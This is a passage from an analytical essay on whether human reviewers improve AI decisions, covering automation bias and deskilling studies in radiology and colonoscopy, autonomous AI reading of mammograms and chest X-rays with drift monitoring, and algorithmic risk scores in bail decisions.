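The right-hand column is *c*, the share of the AI's errors that the radiologists avoided. From the middle column, *w*, the share of the AI's correct suggestions that they departed from, is about 18% to 20%. With an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, the inexperienced radiologists would correct about 6 errors in 100 mammograms and introduce about 14 new ones. The very experienced radiologists would correct about 14 and introduce about 12, so they would barely improve on the AI alone.

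The experiment shows that people can follow bad advice on images they are trained to read, but not how often they do so at work. A program that suggested the wrong rating for 30% of mammograms would probably not reach a clinic, and no patient depended on the ratings in the experiment.

Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of bulging blood vessels in the brain. Nine readers each assessed 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. This doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that experience is a poor predictor of how much AI helps, because a senior radiologist who resists the AI's good advice as well as its bad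 advice will gain little from it.

Warning clinicians that an AI system is unreliable may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after such a warning.

Outside the laboratory, reviewers seem to defer more as they get used to a program. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The data cover more than 100,000 scans. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

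The fall has two possible explanations. The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, and so wrongly overruled it less often. Or they may have been too busy to question its findings, and so also caught fewer false alarms. Agreement rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Patients' death rates did not change, which is reassuring, but deaths are a crude measure of how well radiologists read scans. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them, so the value of the check probably depended a lot on which radiologist was on duty.

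### Reports that AI drafts

When AI drafts a whole report, the reviewer has to check many statements instead of one flag. If a draft contains 10 statements and each has a 98% chance of being right, about 18% of drafts will contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. That makes reviewing the whole report much easier to justify than reviewing any single statement.

Catching the errors may be harder, though. Sánchez is concerned that fluent, assured language could worsen automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. Omissions are a particular problem because a radiologist can check a sentence about an enlarged heart against the image, but a draft that leaves out a small lung nodule contains nothing to check. To notice the omission, the radiologist has to search the scan as if there were no draft, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. A hospital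 could measure *c* by planting known errors in drafts of old cases and counting how many its radiologists correct. The planted errors should include omissions, since a radiologist can catch every false sentence without searching the image for findings the draft left out.

### Does relying on AI erode skill?

A reviewer may also become less able to catch errors. The main evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards.

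A fall of six percentage points would matter for patients, because missed adenomas can become cancers. But the study was observational and compared different patients at different times, so changes in who came for a colonoscopy or how busy the doctors were could explain some of the drop.

A prospective Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

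| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall as large as 28.3% to about 23%. That is slightly smaller than the fall in Poland, so the trial suggests that a fall as large as Poland's is unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

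The trial was also a mild test of whether doctors lose skill after using AI. Doctors aimed for only about 100 colonoscopies with the AI, though some did more. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with it than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning, and their improvement could hide a small loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

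AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors. Together, these studies make loss of skill a plausible risk but not an established one. None lasted long enough to cover a generation of radiologists who have never read scans without AI.

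### The reviewer as a safeguard

The risk is greatest for someone whose only job is to catch the program's rare mistakes. In the screening example, about one in 817 cleared scans contains a cancer the program missed. A radiologist who checks these scans and catches 40% of the missed cancers will find one in about every 2,040 scans. They will get very little practice at finding cancer, and they won't hear about the cancers they miss until months or years later. A law requiring them to sign every report would not raise *c*.

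Still, a human check can be worthwhile even if it rarely catches a cancer. PRAIM's radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal. At that rate, reading 2,040 scans takes about nine hours, a modest amount of time for finding one cancer. This assumes that a radiologist can catch 40% of the program's misses at 16 seconds per scan, which is probably optimistic. At 4%, finding each cancer would take about 90 hours, and the radiologist's false alarms could easily outweigh the benefit.

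A hospital that keeps a reviewer as a safeguard therefore needs to know that person's *c* and *w*. It can estimate both by mixing old scans with known outcomes into the ordinary worklist, which would also give the reviewer practice and quick feedback. Without these estimates, the hospital cannot tell whether the reviewer is catching errors, making no difference or adding errors.

### Better ways to combine people and AI

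One common proposal is for the radiologist to read the image before seeing the AI's answer, which protects against automation bias. In the knee MRI study, when the radiologist's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the radiologist switched to the wrong answer only 9% of the time. But reading first seems to make people stubborn. When the radiologist was wrong and the AI was right, the radiologist kept the wrong answer 84% of the time. All seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed used this order, and in four of them the clinicians did no better than the AI.

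A stricter rule for overturning the AI would deal with that problem. Suppose that a program errs in 5% of cases, each radiologist errs in 10%, and their errors are independent. One radiologist reads every case without seeing the program's answer. If the radiologist and the program agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second radiologist decides, also without seeing the program's answer. Both radiologists have to be wrong to overturn a right answer, so *w* is 10% × 10% = 1%. Both have to be right to correct a wrong one, so *c* is 90% × 90% = 81%. The error rate falls from 5% to 1.9%, even though each radiologist is less accurate than the program. Only 14% of cases need a second radiologist.

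The gain is smaller if the errors overlap. If half of the program's errors are in cases that every radiologist also gets wrong, the error rate falls only to about 3.4%. That is still better than the program alone, but this design requires at least one full human reading of every case, so it saves much less than removing the human would. The MASAI trial tested a similar but cheaper design, in which AI took over part of the second reader's work.

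Another option is to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and have people decide the rest. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for lung opacities in their experiment, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs society less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If a miss is costly enough, people should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's scores, and the AI should decide the rest alone. In medicine a miss can easily cost far more than $100, so even an AI that beat 78% of radiologists was not good enough to replace them on every X-ray.

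*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this kind of split directly, though with members of the public instead of radiologists. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's score | 72.3% |
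| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its score | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its score | 74.9% |

Splitting the cases between the AI and people worked better than using the AI alone or having people use AI for every statement. Showing people the AI's score on the uncertain cases barely improved the results. The participants' main mistake was overconfidence. Of the statements they marked as definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure.

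The advantage of splitting cases shrank as the AI improved. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This is the strongest evidence for premise 2, because it suggests that even a well-designed human check can lose its value within about two years. But this evidence comes from untrained people checking facts, and trained radiologists have more to contribute. A split by confidence also fails if the AI's confidence is unreliable.

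How much a human reviewer can add depends partly on knowing things the AI doesn't. In Agarwal's experiment, clinical history improved the radiologists' readings, and the AI had no access to it. Giving the AI the patient's full record may make it more accurate but leave the radiologist with less to add.

Developers could also build programs to complement people. Alex Moehring, who worked on both experiments, suggested in an interview with MIT that they train AI to focus on information the human is not using. For example, a program could specialise in the faint nodules that radiologists tend to overlook and leave large masses to them. It might be less accurate on its own than a program trained only for accuracy, but it could be the better choice for a hospital that keeps its radiologists.

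## Letting AI report images that no doctor reads

Premise 3 of the argument from accuracy is that a hospital can catch a program's failures without a person checking every result. Regulators have accepted some version of this premise for three imaging programs, which are already allowed to issue results that no doctor has reviewed.

### Three programs that work alone

IDx-DR is an AI program that detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the program in April 2018, and The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas. Without a clinician interpreting the photographs, the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another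 test in a year.

ChestLink, a program made by Oxipit, reports chest X-rays in Europe. Ranschaert, a visiting professor at Ghent University, explains on Oxipit's website that it issues a report only when it is highly confident that an X-ray shows no abnormality. Radiologists read the rest. Ranschaert estimates that autonomous AI can handle 20% to 40% of chest X-rays in a general hospital.

Mammograms followed in September 2026, when Vara (2026), the Berlin company whose software the radiologists in PRAIM used, announced that it had received European certification for "autonomous triage". The program reports clearly normal examinations by itself, and at least one radiologist must read each of the others. The certificate covers organised screening but not women who come to a clinic with symptoms. Screening programmes can use the software now if their national guidelines allow it, though Vara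 doesn't expect them to switch immediately.

| Program | Images | What it can report alone | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Retinal photographs | Whether the patient needs an eye specialist | Patients with positive results, to a specialist |
| ChestLink | Chest X-rays | Normal X-rays | All other X-rays, to a radiologist |
| Vara | Screening mammograms | Clearly normal mammograms | All other mammograms, to at least one radiologist |

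With all three programs, a specialist sees the patients or images that the program flags and can correct a false alarm, but nobody routinely looks at the ones it clears. The programs' safety therefore depends on how few sick patients they clear and how soon someone notices if that number rises.

Vara addresses the second problem with a monitoring system called ATMON, which it credits for the certificate more than the AI model. ATMON sets each site's operating point, the score below which a mammogram counts as clearly normal. It then tracks changes in scanners, technical faults, recall rates, cancer detection rates and other daily figures. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every mammogram. Vara doesn't give the limits in its announcements, or say how often ATMON has caught a fault.

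Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, compares the arrangement to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots. Pilots are already in the cockpit, but a screening site may not have enough radiologists to take over. In PRAIM, the software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If a site let the software report that share, its radiologists would have 2.3 times as many examinations to read on the day ATMON switched the site back. A site that had cut its staff in the meantime would have to find more radiologists or make women wait for their results.

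### Trials of clearing mammograms

Vara cites PRAIM as an important part of the evidence for its certificate, but PRAIM tested a different mode, in which two radiologists read every examination, including those the software had tagged as normal. Vara also funded the study, as MedTech Dive notes. Besides PRAIM, Vara's announcements cite only the company's seven years of monitoring data, and no trial of the certified mode.

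Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group, instead of 17.6% more, and would have recalled 15% fewer women. This is encouraging, but they did the calculation after the fact, and it depends on the same statistical correction as PRAIM's main result.

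ScreenTrustCAD planned such a comparison from the start. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and a program from the Korean company Lunit read the mammograms of 55,581 women, without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The team could then work out what each combination of readers would have found:

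| | Two radiologists | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged for discussion | 4,104 | 3,162 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 861 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 246 |

"AI alone" is a slightly misleading label, because radiologists dismissed nearly three quarters of the mammograms the program flagged. The result is evidence for a plan like Katz's, in which radiologists see only the flagged cases. Under that plan, the hospital would have found 4 fewer cancers and recalled 47% fewer women.

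The trial's non-inferiority margin was generous, at 15% fewer cancers. Dembrower and colleagues chose it because the least sensitive quarter of radiologists in an earlier study had been 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. The trial also took place at one hospital with one make of scanner, and it excluded 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated the program for them. Dembrower and colleagues say that AI should not read alone until it takes account of earlier mammograms and of symptoms, such as a lump the woman has noticed.

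The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a design closer to Vara's. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the trial compared ordinary double reading of 31,301 women's mammograms with a method in which the program Transpara cleared the low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second method reduced reading by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, which is about 7 more women recalled for each extra cancer found.

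The rise in detection must have come from the help that radiologists got with the mammograms they read, since leaving the others unread could only reduce detection. A clinic could use that help and still have radiologists read every mammogram. Premise 3 depends on how many cancers were in the mammograms that the program cleared.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an article by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, says the AI method missed 11 cancers and ordinary reading missed 54. That difference of 43 doesn't fit the detection rates, which imply that the AI method found about 30 more cancers. A likely explanation is that the 11 are only the cancers in examinations the AI cleared, and that radiologists missed about a dozen more in the examinations they read. ScreenPoint Medical also states that Transpara isn't certified for autonomous use.

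Radiologists read every mammogram in all three studies, so the researchers could count the cancers that the program would have cleared:

| Study | Examinations cleared | Cancers found among them | Cancers per 10,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 262,055 (57%) | 45 | 1.7 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 52,419 (94%) | 23 | 4.4 |
| AITIC | about 19,900 (64%) | 11 | about 5.5 |

The 45 cancers in PRAIM were 1.6% of all the cancers found in the study. Earlier programs probably missed more. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019), leaving about half of the examinations unread would have missed 7% of the cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a recent Norwegian study of three-dimensional mammograms, in which AI could have reduced reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

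### Three wrong results in 10,000

The rates in the table are close to the 3 wrong negative results in 10,000 that the hospital chief David Lubarsky gave. In the earlier example, 60 of 10,000 women had cancer. Calling everyone healthy would miss all 60, so missing only 3 implies a sensitivity of about 95%.

That is well above the 80.5% that AI-supported reading achieved in the MASAI trial, because MASAI also counted interval cancers as misses, while the table above counts only cancers that radiologists found at the time. If 3 in 10,000 negative results are wrong by the table's standard, several times as many could prove wrong after two years of follow-up.

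The lower count is still the right measure of what a hospital loses by dropping the human check, because radiologists can't protect against a cancer they would have missed anyway. In PRAIM, dropping the check would have missed 45 cancers among 262,055 women. Two radiologists read each examination. Readings of examinations tagged as normal typically took 16 seconds, but a few took much longer, so the average was 39 seconds. At that average, the radiologists spent about 126 hours on these examinations for each cancer they found.

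They also recalled 3,067 of the women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and 3,022 of them were healthy, which is 67 false alarms for each cancer. Even ignoring the radiologists' time, reading these examinations was worthwhile only if a missed cancer is more than 67 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would say that it is, but a radiologist could probably do more good by spending 126 hours on other work, which is the best argument for letting AI clear mammograms.

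The true loss may be larger than 45 cancers. Radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged as normal when neither of them used the AI viewer, but only 1.3 when at least one did. Those who saw the tag may have searched less carefully, which would be automation bias. Or they may have switched to their usual viewer when something looked odd, which would have moved harder cases into the group read without the AI viewer. Even at the higher rate, radiologists would have to read about 4,300 of these examinations to find one cancer.

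### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Unlike most women at a breast screening, most hospital patients who get a chest X-ray are not healthy. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark tested a program on the X-rays of 1,529 patients, 1,100 of which were abnormal. The program flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while radiologists had identified 72.3% in their original reports. For critical findings, the program flagged 99.8% and the radiologists had identified 93.5%.

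The program achieved this by clearing only 130 X-rays, of which 120 were normal and 10 were abnormal, one of them critically. So about 1 in 13 of its "normal" results was wrong. The share was that high despite a sensitivity of 99.1% because 72% of the patients had something abnormal. The program was still much safer than the radiologists, who missed 299 abnormal X-rays in their reports, 39 of them critical. But it would save little work, since the 120 normal X-rays were only 7.8% of the total. Ranschaert's estimate of 20% to 40% looks optimistic for a hospital like this one.

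The reduction in workload depends on the patients and the threshold. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, a study at several hospitals, found that AI could clear half of the normal X-rays, which would reduce reading by 15%. It discusses an earlier primary care study in which nearly half of all X-rays were normal, so the reduction could be larger in primary care.

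Plesner and colleagues tried three thresholds in a second study in 2024, which also counted X-rays with only unimportant findings as "unremarkable". AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results:

| Sensitivity for X-rays with important findings | Unremarkable X-rays cleared |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% |
| 99% | 47.1% |
| 98% | 52.7% |

Going from 99% to 98% would double the number of missed X-rays and clear only a few more unremarkable ones, so it is hard to see why a hospital would choose 98%. Choosing between 99.9% and 99% is more difficult, because going down to 99% nearly doubles the number of unremarkable X-rays cleared but multiplies the misses by ten.

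The 2024 study also found that AI's misses tend to be more serious than radiologists'. When AI was set to about the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports (87.2%), it made critical misses in 2.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray*. Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists interpreting an X-ray in light of the patient's condition, which the program doesn't know. A radiologist may miss a faint shadow in a healthy-looking patient but look much harder at the X-ray of a patient with a fever.

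An AI that clears X-rays by itself therefore has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe. Plesner thinks this is possible. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), he estimated that AI could report more than 20% of all chest X-rays at his hospitals with fewer clinically relevant errors than radiologists make now. But both studies used old X-rays, and Plesner wants the method tested on current patients before hospitals adopt it widely.

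Much of the financial benefit comes only when radiologists stop looking at normal images. In McGill Delve's *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act*, the radiologist Khashayar Rafat Zand gives the example of 25,000 chest X-rays a year for Canadian visa applicants, which now cost $250,000 to read. If radiologists still glance at each normal X-ray for $8, the cost falls to $200,500. If normal X-rays need only an institutional sign-off at 50 cents each, it falls to $14,875. Adding the $1 that the AI company would receive for each normal X-ray brings these totals to about $225,000 and $40,000, which are savings of 10% and 84%.

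### How long a fault can stay hidden

Programs that perform well in a trial can get worse later, which is called drift. New scanners, software updates or a change in who comes for screening can all cause it. When Kelly and colleagues connected Google's mammography program to London clinics, its recalls rose sharply, and the team had to choose new thresholds. In 2023, Dembrower and colleagues wrote that no quality assurance protocols existed for detecting and correcting drift, and called this a key barrier to using AI in health care.

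Suppose that a program normally misses 3 cancers per 10,000 mammograms it clears, and that a fault doubles this to 6. A monitoring team counts the misses. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the doubling. If p₀ is the normal rate of misses and p₁ is the doubled rate, the number of cleared mammograms the team needs is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √p₀ + 0.842 × √p₁) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

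With p₀ = 0.0003 and p₁ = 0.0006, n is about 27,000. Among that many cleared mammograms, the team would expect about 8 misses normally and 16 after the fault.

PRAIM's 12 sites each screened about 23,000 women a year on average, and the software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. At that rate, an average site would take about two years to clear 27,000 mammograms. If no radiologist reads them, the team learns of the misses only when women are diagnosed later, and interval cancers can take up to two more years to appear. By then the site would have cleared about 26,000 more mammograms, adding about 8 extra misses to the first 8.

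The daily figures that ATMON monitors react much faster. If a new scanner lowered scores enough to raise the share of mammograms cleared from 57% to 60%, the same kind of calculation gives about 1,700 examinations to detect the change, which is less than a month of screening at an average site. Many technical faults probably affect scores in this way, and ATMON is a reasonable safeguard against those.

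A fault that affects only one uncommon type of tumour is much harder to spot. It could double the misses from 3 to 6 per 10,000 while changing the share of mammograms the program clears by less than 0.03 percentage points. The cancer detection rate, which ATMON also tracks, would fall by less than 3%. Confirming such a small drop would take more than a million examinations, or over 50 years at one site. A radiologist reading the cleared mammograms might notice such a tumour on the first day, but the earlier evidence on how well people check a program's normal results gives little reason to expect this.

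Pooling data from many sites would help. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If all the sites using it adopted autonomous triage, together they would clear 27,000 mammograms in less than a week, and enough interval cancers might appear within months to reveal a fault that all the sites shared. But the national average could hide a fault at a single site.

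Re-reading a random sample of cleared mammograms would avoid the wait for interval cancers to appear. At PRAIM's average reading time of 39 seconds, one radiologist could re-read 27,000 mammograms in about 290 hours. A national programme could easily manage that, but a single site would have to re-read everything it had cleared over two years. The audit would work only if the radiologist could see the cancers the AI had missed. The team could test this by mixing known cancers into the sample.

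AITIC's researchers also want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the program's performance in place before mammograms go unread, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. The image checks matter because a radiologist who opens a blurred or badly positioned mammogram can ask for another one. If no one opens it, the program may clear an image that doesn't show the whole breast.

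### Should a chest X-ray be like a blood count?

ChestLink reports only normal X-rays. At RSNA's annual meeting in December 2025, two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated whether AI should report chest X-rays in general on its own. Saurabh Jha argued that it should, and Warren Gefter argued that it shouldn't. Amy Hong of Stanford judged the debate.

Jha argued that hospitals take so many chest X-rays that each one is now a data point for managing a patient rather than a way to make a diagnosis. Doctors order them, for example, to check that a feeding tube is in the right place. In *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Carey quotes his comparison with an automated blood test: "a pathologist doesn't re-verify the white blood cell count". For X-rays taken at the bedside, Jha wants AI to report only where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs are better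 or worse aerated, and whether a lung has collapsed. According to Klenske, Jha also argued that having a radiologist check every X-ray defeats the purpose of using AI, and that some studies have found that chest radiologists do worse with AI than without it.

The comparison is good in some ways. Few patients would want a pathologist to recount their blood cells by hand, and a hospital that insisted on it would waste a lot of skilled time. But a blood analyser measures a defined quantity, and laboratories regularly check it by running samples with known values. A hospital could test a program every morning on stored X-rays with known answers, but this would check only the software and would not reveal that a new X-ray machine was producing images the software reads badly.

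A chest X-ray can also show things that nobody was looking for. Jha's short report limits the X-ray to three fixed questions, which makes it more like a blood count, but the report would leave out an early lung tumour in a patient who needed a tube checked. That may be acceptable for a patient in intensive care who has an X-ray every day, but less so for someone who has had no other imaging. Checking tubes and lines is also still hard for some general-purpose models.

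Gefter replied that AI is not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to report all chest X-rays alone. He cited AI-written reports that described a hip replacement on a chest X-ray, or compared the image with earlier ones that didn't exist. He also said autonomous AI would need continuous, real-time detection of drift, which did "not exist currently". Nine months later, Vara announced ATMON's role in its certificate, though this was for mammograms, not chest X-rays.

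At the session, Hong said that both speakers were right. She later moved closer to Gefter's view, calling AI a strong co-pilot but "still a weak soloist" in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. She estimates that 15% to 20% of AI-written reports contain statements with no basis in what the program was given. When she compared four programs, 5% to 55% of reports contained such statements, and radiologists found 28% to 67% of reports acceptable, depending on the program. She expects developers to solve this problem soon, and she wants clear rules on who is responsible when AI misses something.

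The two sides disagree less than the debate's format suggests. Invented findings are a much smaller problem for a program that can only issue normal reports than for one that writes full reports. Gefter accepted that AI does well at identifying normal chest X-rays, and at screening for tuberculosis where the disease is common and doctors are scarce. Jha wants radiologists to stay involved through quality control. They still disagree about whether AI can report abnormal X-rays alone, and neither ChestLink's approval nor the Danish studies support letting it do so.

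### Where there is no radiologist

In many places, the alternative to an AI reading is a long wait or no reading at all. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* looked back at 93,319 chest X-rays from county and township clinics in Yichang, China. These clinics had radiologists, but tuberculosis is rare among their patients and the radiologists missed most of it:

| | Radiologists alone | AI alone |
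|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis cases found, of 273 | 70 | 229 |
| Patients flagged | 679 | 13,515 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 10.3% | 1.7% |

The AI flagged all 70 patients the radiologists had found, so having radiologists read the X-rays it cleared would have found no more cases of tuberculosis. It also raised about 80 more false alarms for each extra case it found. If a clinic has a cheap laboratory test for tuberculosis, those false alarms may be acceptable, because an untreated patient can infect other people. Without such a test, the clinic would have over 13,000 worried patients and no way to tell which 229 are ill.

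Having radiologists review the flags could undo much of the benefit. In one design from the study, they would read only the 13,515 flagged X-rays, which would reduce their reading by 85.5%. They would find 70 to 229 of the cases, depending on how much they trusted the AI. A radiologist who saw no tuberculosis on an X-ray the first time may well dismiss the flag. Sending flagged patients straight to the laboratory would avoid this, and would also work in a clinic that has no radiologist.

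A program can do harm by clearing someone who is ill, even where nobody would otherwise read the X-rays, because a patient with a cough may stop seeking help after a normal result. The AI in Yichang cleared 44 patients who had tuberculosis. The X-rays may also have shown tumours or heart disease, which a program built for tuberculosis would not report.

Monitoring is hardest in these places. A clinic without a radiologist can't re-read a sample of X-rays itself, and a poor region may have no reliable register of later diagnoses. A radiologist elsewhere could re-read some images online. Testing cleared patients at random would be expensive, since only about 1 in 1,800 cleared patients in Yichang had tuberculosis. It would be cheaper to start with patients who later test positive at a laboratory after developing symptoms, and check whether the program had cleared their earlier X-rays.

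## Whether algorithms predict better than judges

In criminal courts, the closest thing to an imaging AI is a risk score, an algorithm's estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Many American judges see one when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and some see one at sentencing, but judges still make the final decision. The case for letting the algorithm decide alone starts from the same two premises as in imaging, that the algorithm makes fewer errors and that letting a person overrule it does not improve the result.

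### What a risk score takes in and puts out

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known tools, uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on separate six-level scales, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A local formula can turn these into a recommendation, such as release on a signature or cash bail. The formula reflects how much risk local officials will tolerate, so two counties can make different recommendations about the same defendant.

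Most tools of this kind are simple. They give each fact a weight and add up the results, as in a logistic regression:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here *p* is the chance of reoffending, each x is a fact such as the number of earlier convictions, and each b is a weight that researchers estimate from past cases. The PSA's designers appear to have rounded its weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses 137 features. Its maker, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), publishes little about how the tool combines them.

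Modern machine learning is rare in this field. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, identified only one such tool in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. In simulations, machine learning has not consistently outperformed the older methods. Its advantage is greatest with data such as images, which contain a huge number of values in complicated patterns, whereas a defendant's record consists of a handful of facts. Rapid progress in reading scans is therefore little reason to expect similar progress in predicting crime.

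Many states nevertheless use the tools before trial, according to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025). Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) lists Alabama, Illinois and Oregon among the states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing.

Court risk assessment tools predict better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. In the larger studies of sentencing tools, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The average for AI in mammography was about 0.89. A cancer is already present when a mammogram is taken, while a future crime may depend on later events, such as losing a job, so the gap doesn't mean that the court tools are badly designed. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tried to build a better predictor than the one Virginia's courts use.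 Even under ideal conditions, their predictor explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

### What counts as a correct prediction

A biopsy can confirm that a woman has cancer, but researchers have no such test for whether a person has committed a crime, so they usually count rearrests or new convictions. These depend on the police as well as the defendant. If police arrest 40% of the people who commit crimes in one neighbourhood and 20% in another, residents of the first will look twice as dangerous in the data even if both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. An algorithm that learns this pattern will also appear accurate when researchers test it, because they test it on the same kind of records. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome because the court sees who turns up.

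A second difficulty is that nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. This selective labels problem would be harmless if judges jailed people at random, but they act partly on things that the records leave out. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and half of them have gang tattoos. If released, those with tattoos have a 60% chance of reoffending and the others 20%. A judge who notices the tattoos jails the 50 who have them and releases the rest, of whom 10 reoffend. A researcher who sees only the records will conclude that people like this have a 20% risk and that 20 would reoffend if all 100 were released, when the true number is 40. An algorithm trained on these records would recommend releasing everyone, and in a careless test it would appear to beat the judge.

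The judge's decision also changes the outcome being predicted. Jailing someone prevents that person from committing most crimes for a while, and may make later crimes more or less likely, whereas reading a mammogram doesn't change whether the woman has cancer. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration reduced reoffending on balance for up to seven years after sentencing. Release can also come with drug testing or monitoring. A defendant who commits no crime under those conditions might have committed one without them, so the algorithm's prediction of a new crime could have been reasonable even though none happened.

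Judges sometimes base decisions on more than risk. A judge may send a low-risk person to prison because the crime was serious, or spare a high-risk person because they are young. Treating these decisions as predictions would make judges look worse at predicting than they are. This is less of a problem for bail than for sentencing, because the law usually limits bail decisions to the risk that the defendant will flee or commit a new crime.

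### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence for premise 1 is a bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review. Kleinberg's team trained a program on New York City arrest records to predict misconduct before trial, which mainly meant failing to appear in court. The program builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

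The team dealt with selective labels by using the fact that courts assigned cases to judges at random and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. Random assignment makes the two groups similar. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge 80. The program can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, and jail the 10 it rates riskiest. That leaves 80 released defendants, whose record the researchers can compare with that of the strict judge's 80 without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

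This doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the team repeated its simulations under different assumptions about how much riskier these defendants were than their records suggested.

The estimates suggested that following the program's recommendations could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while also narrowing racial disparities. "Crime" is a misleading word here, because the outcome is mostly missed court dates, but a city would still have good reason to want a program that could let it jail 40% fewer people without more of them missing court.

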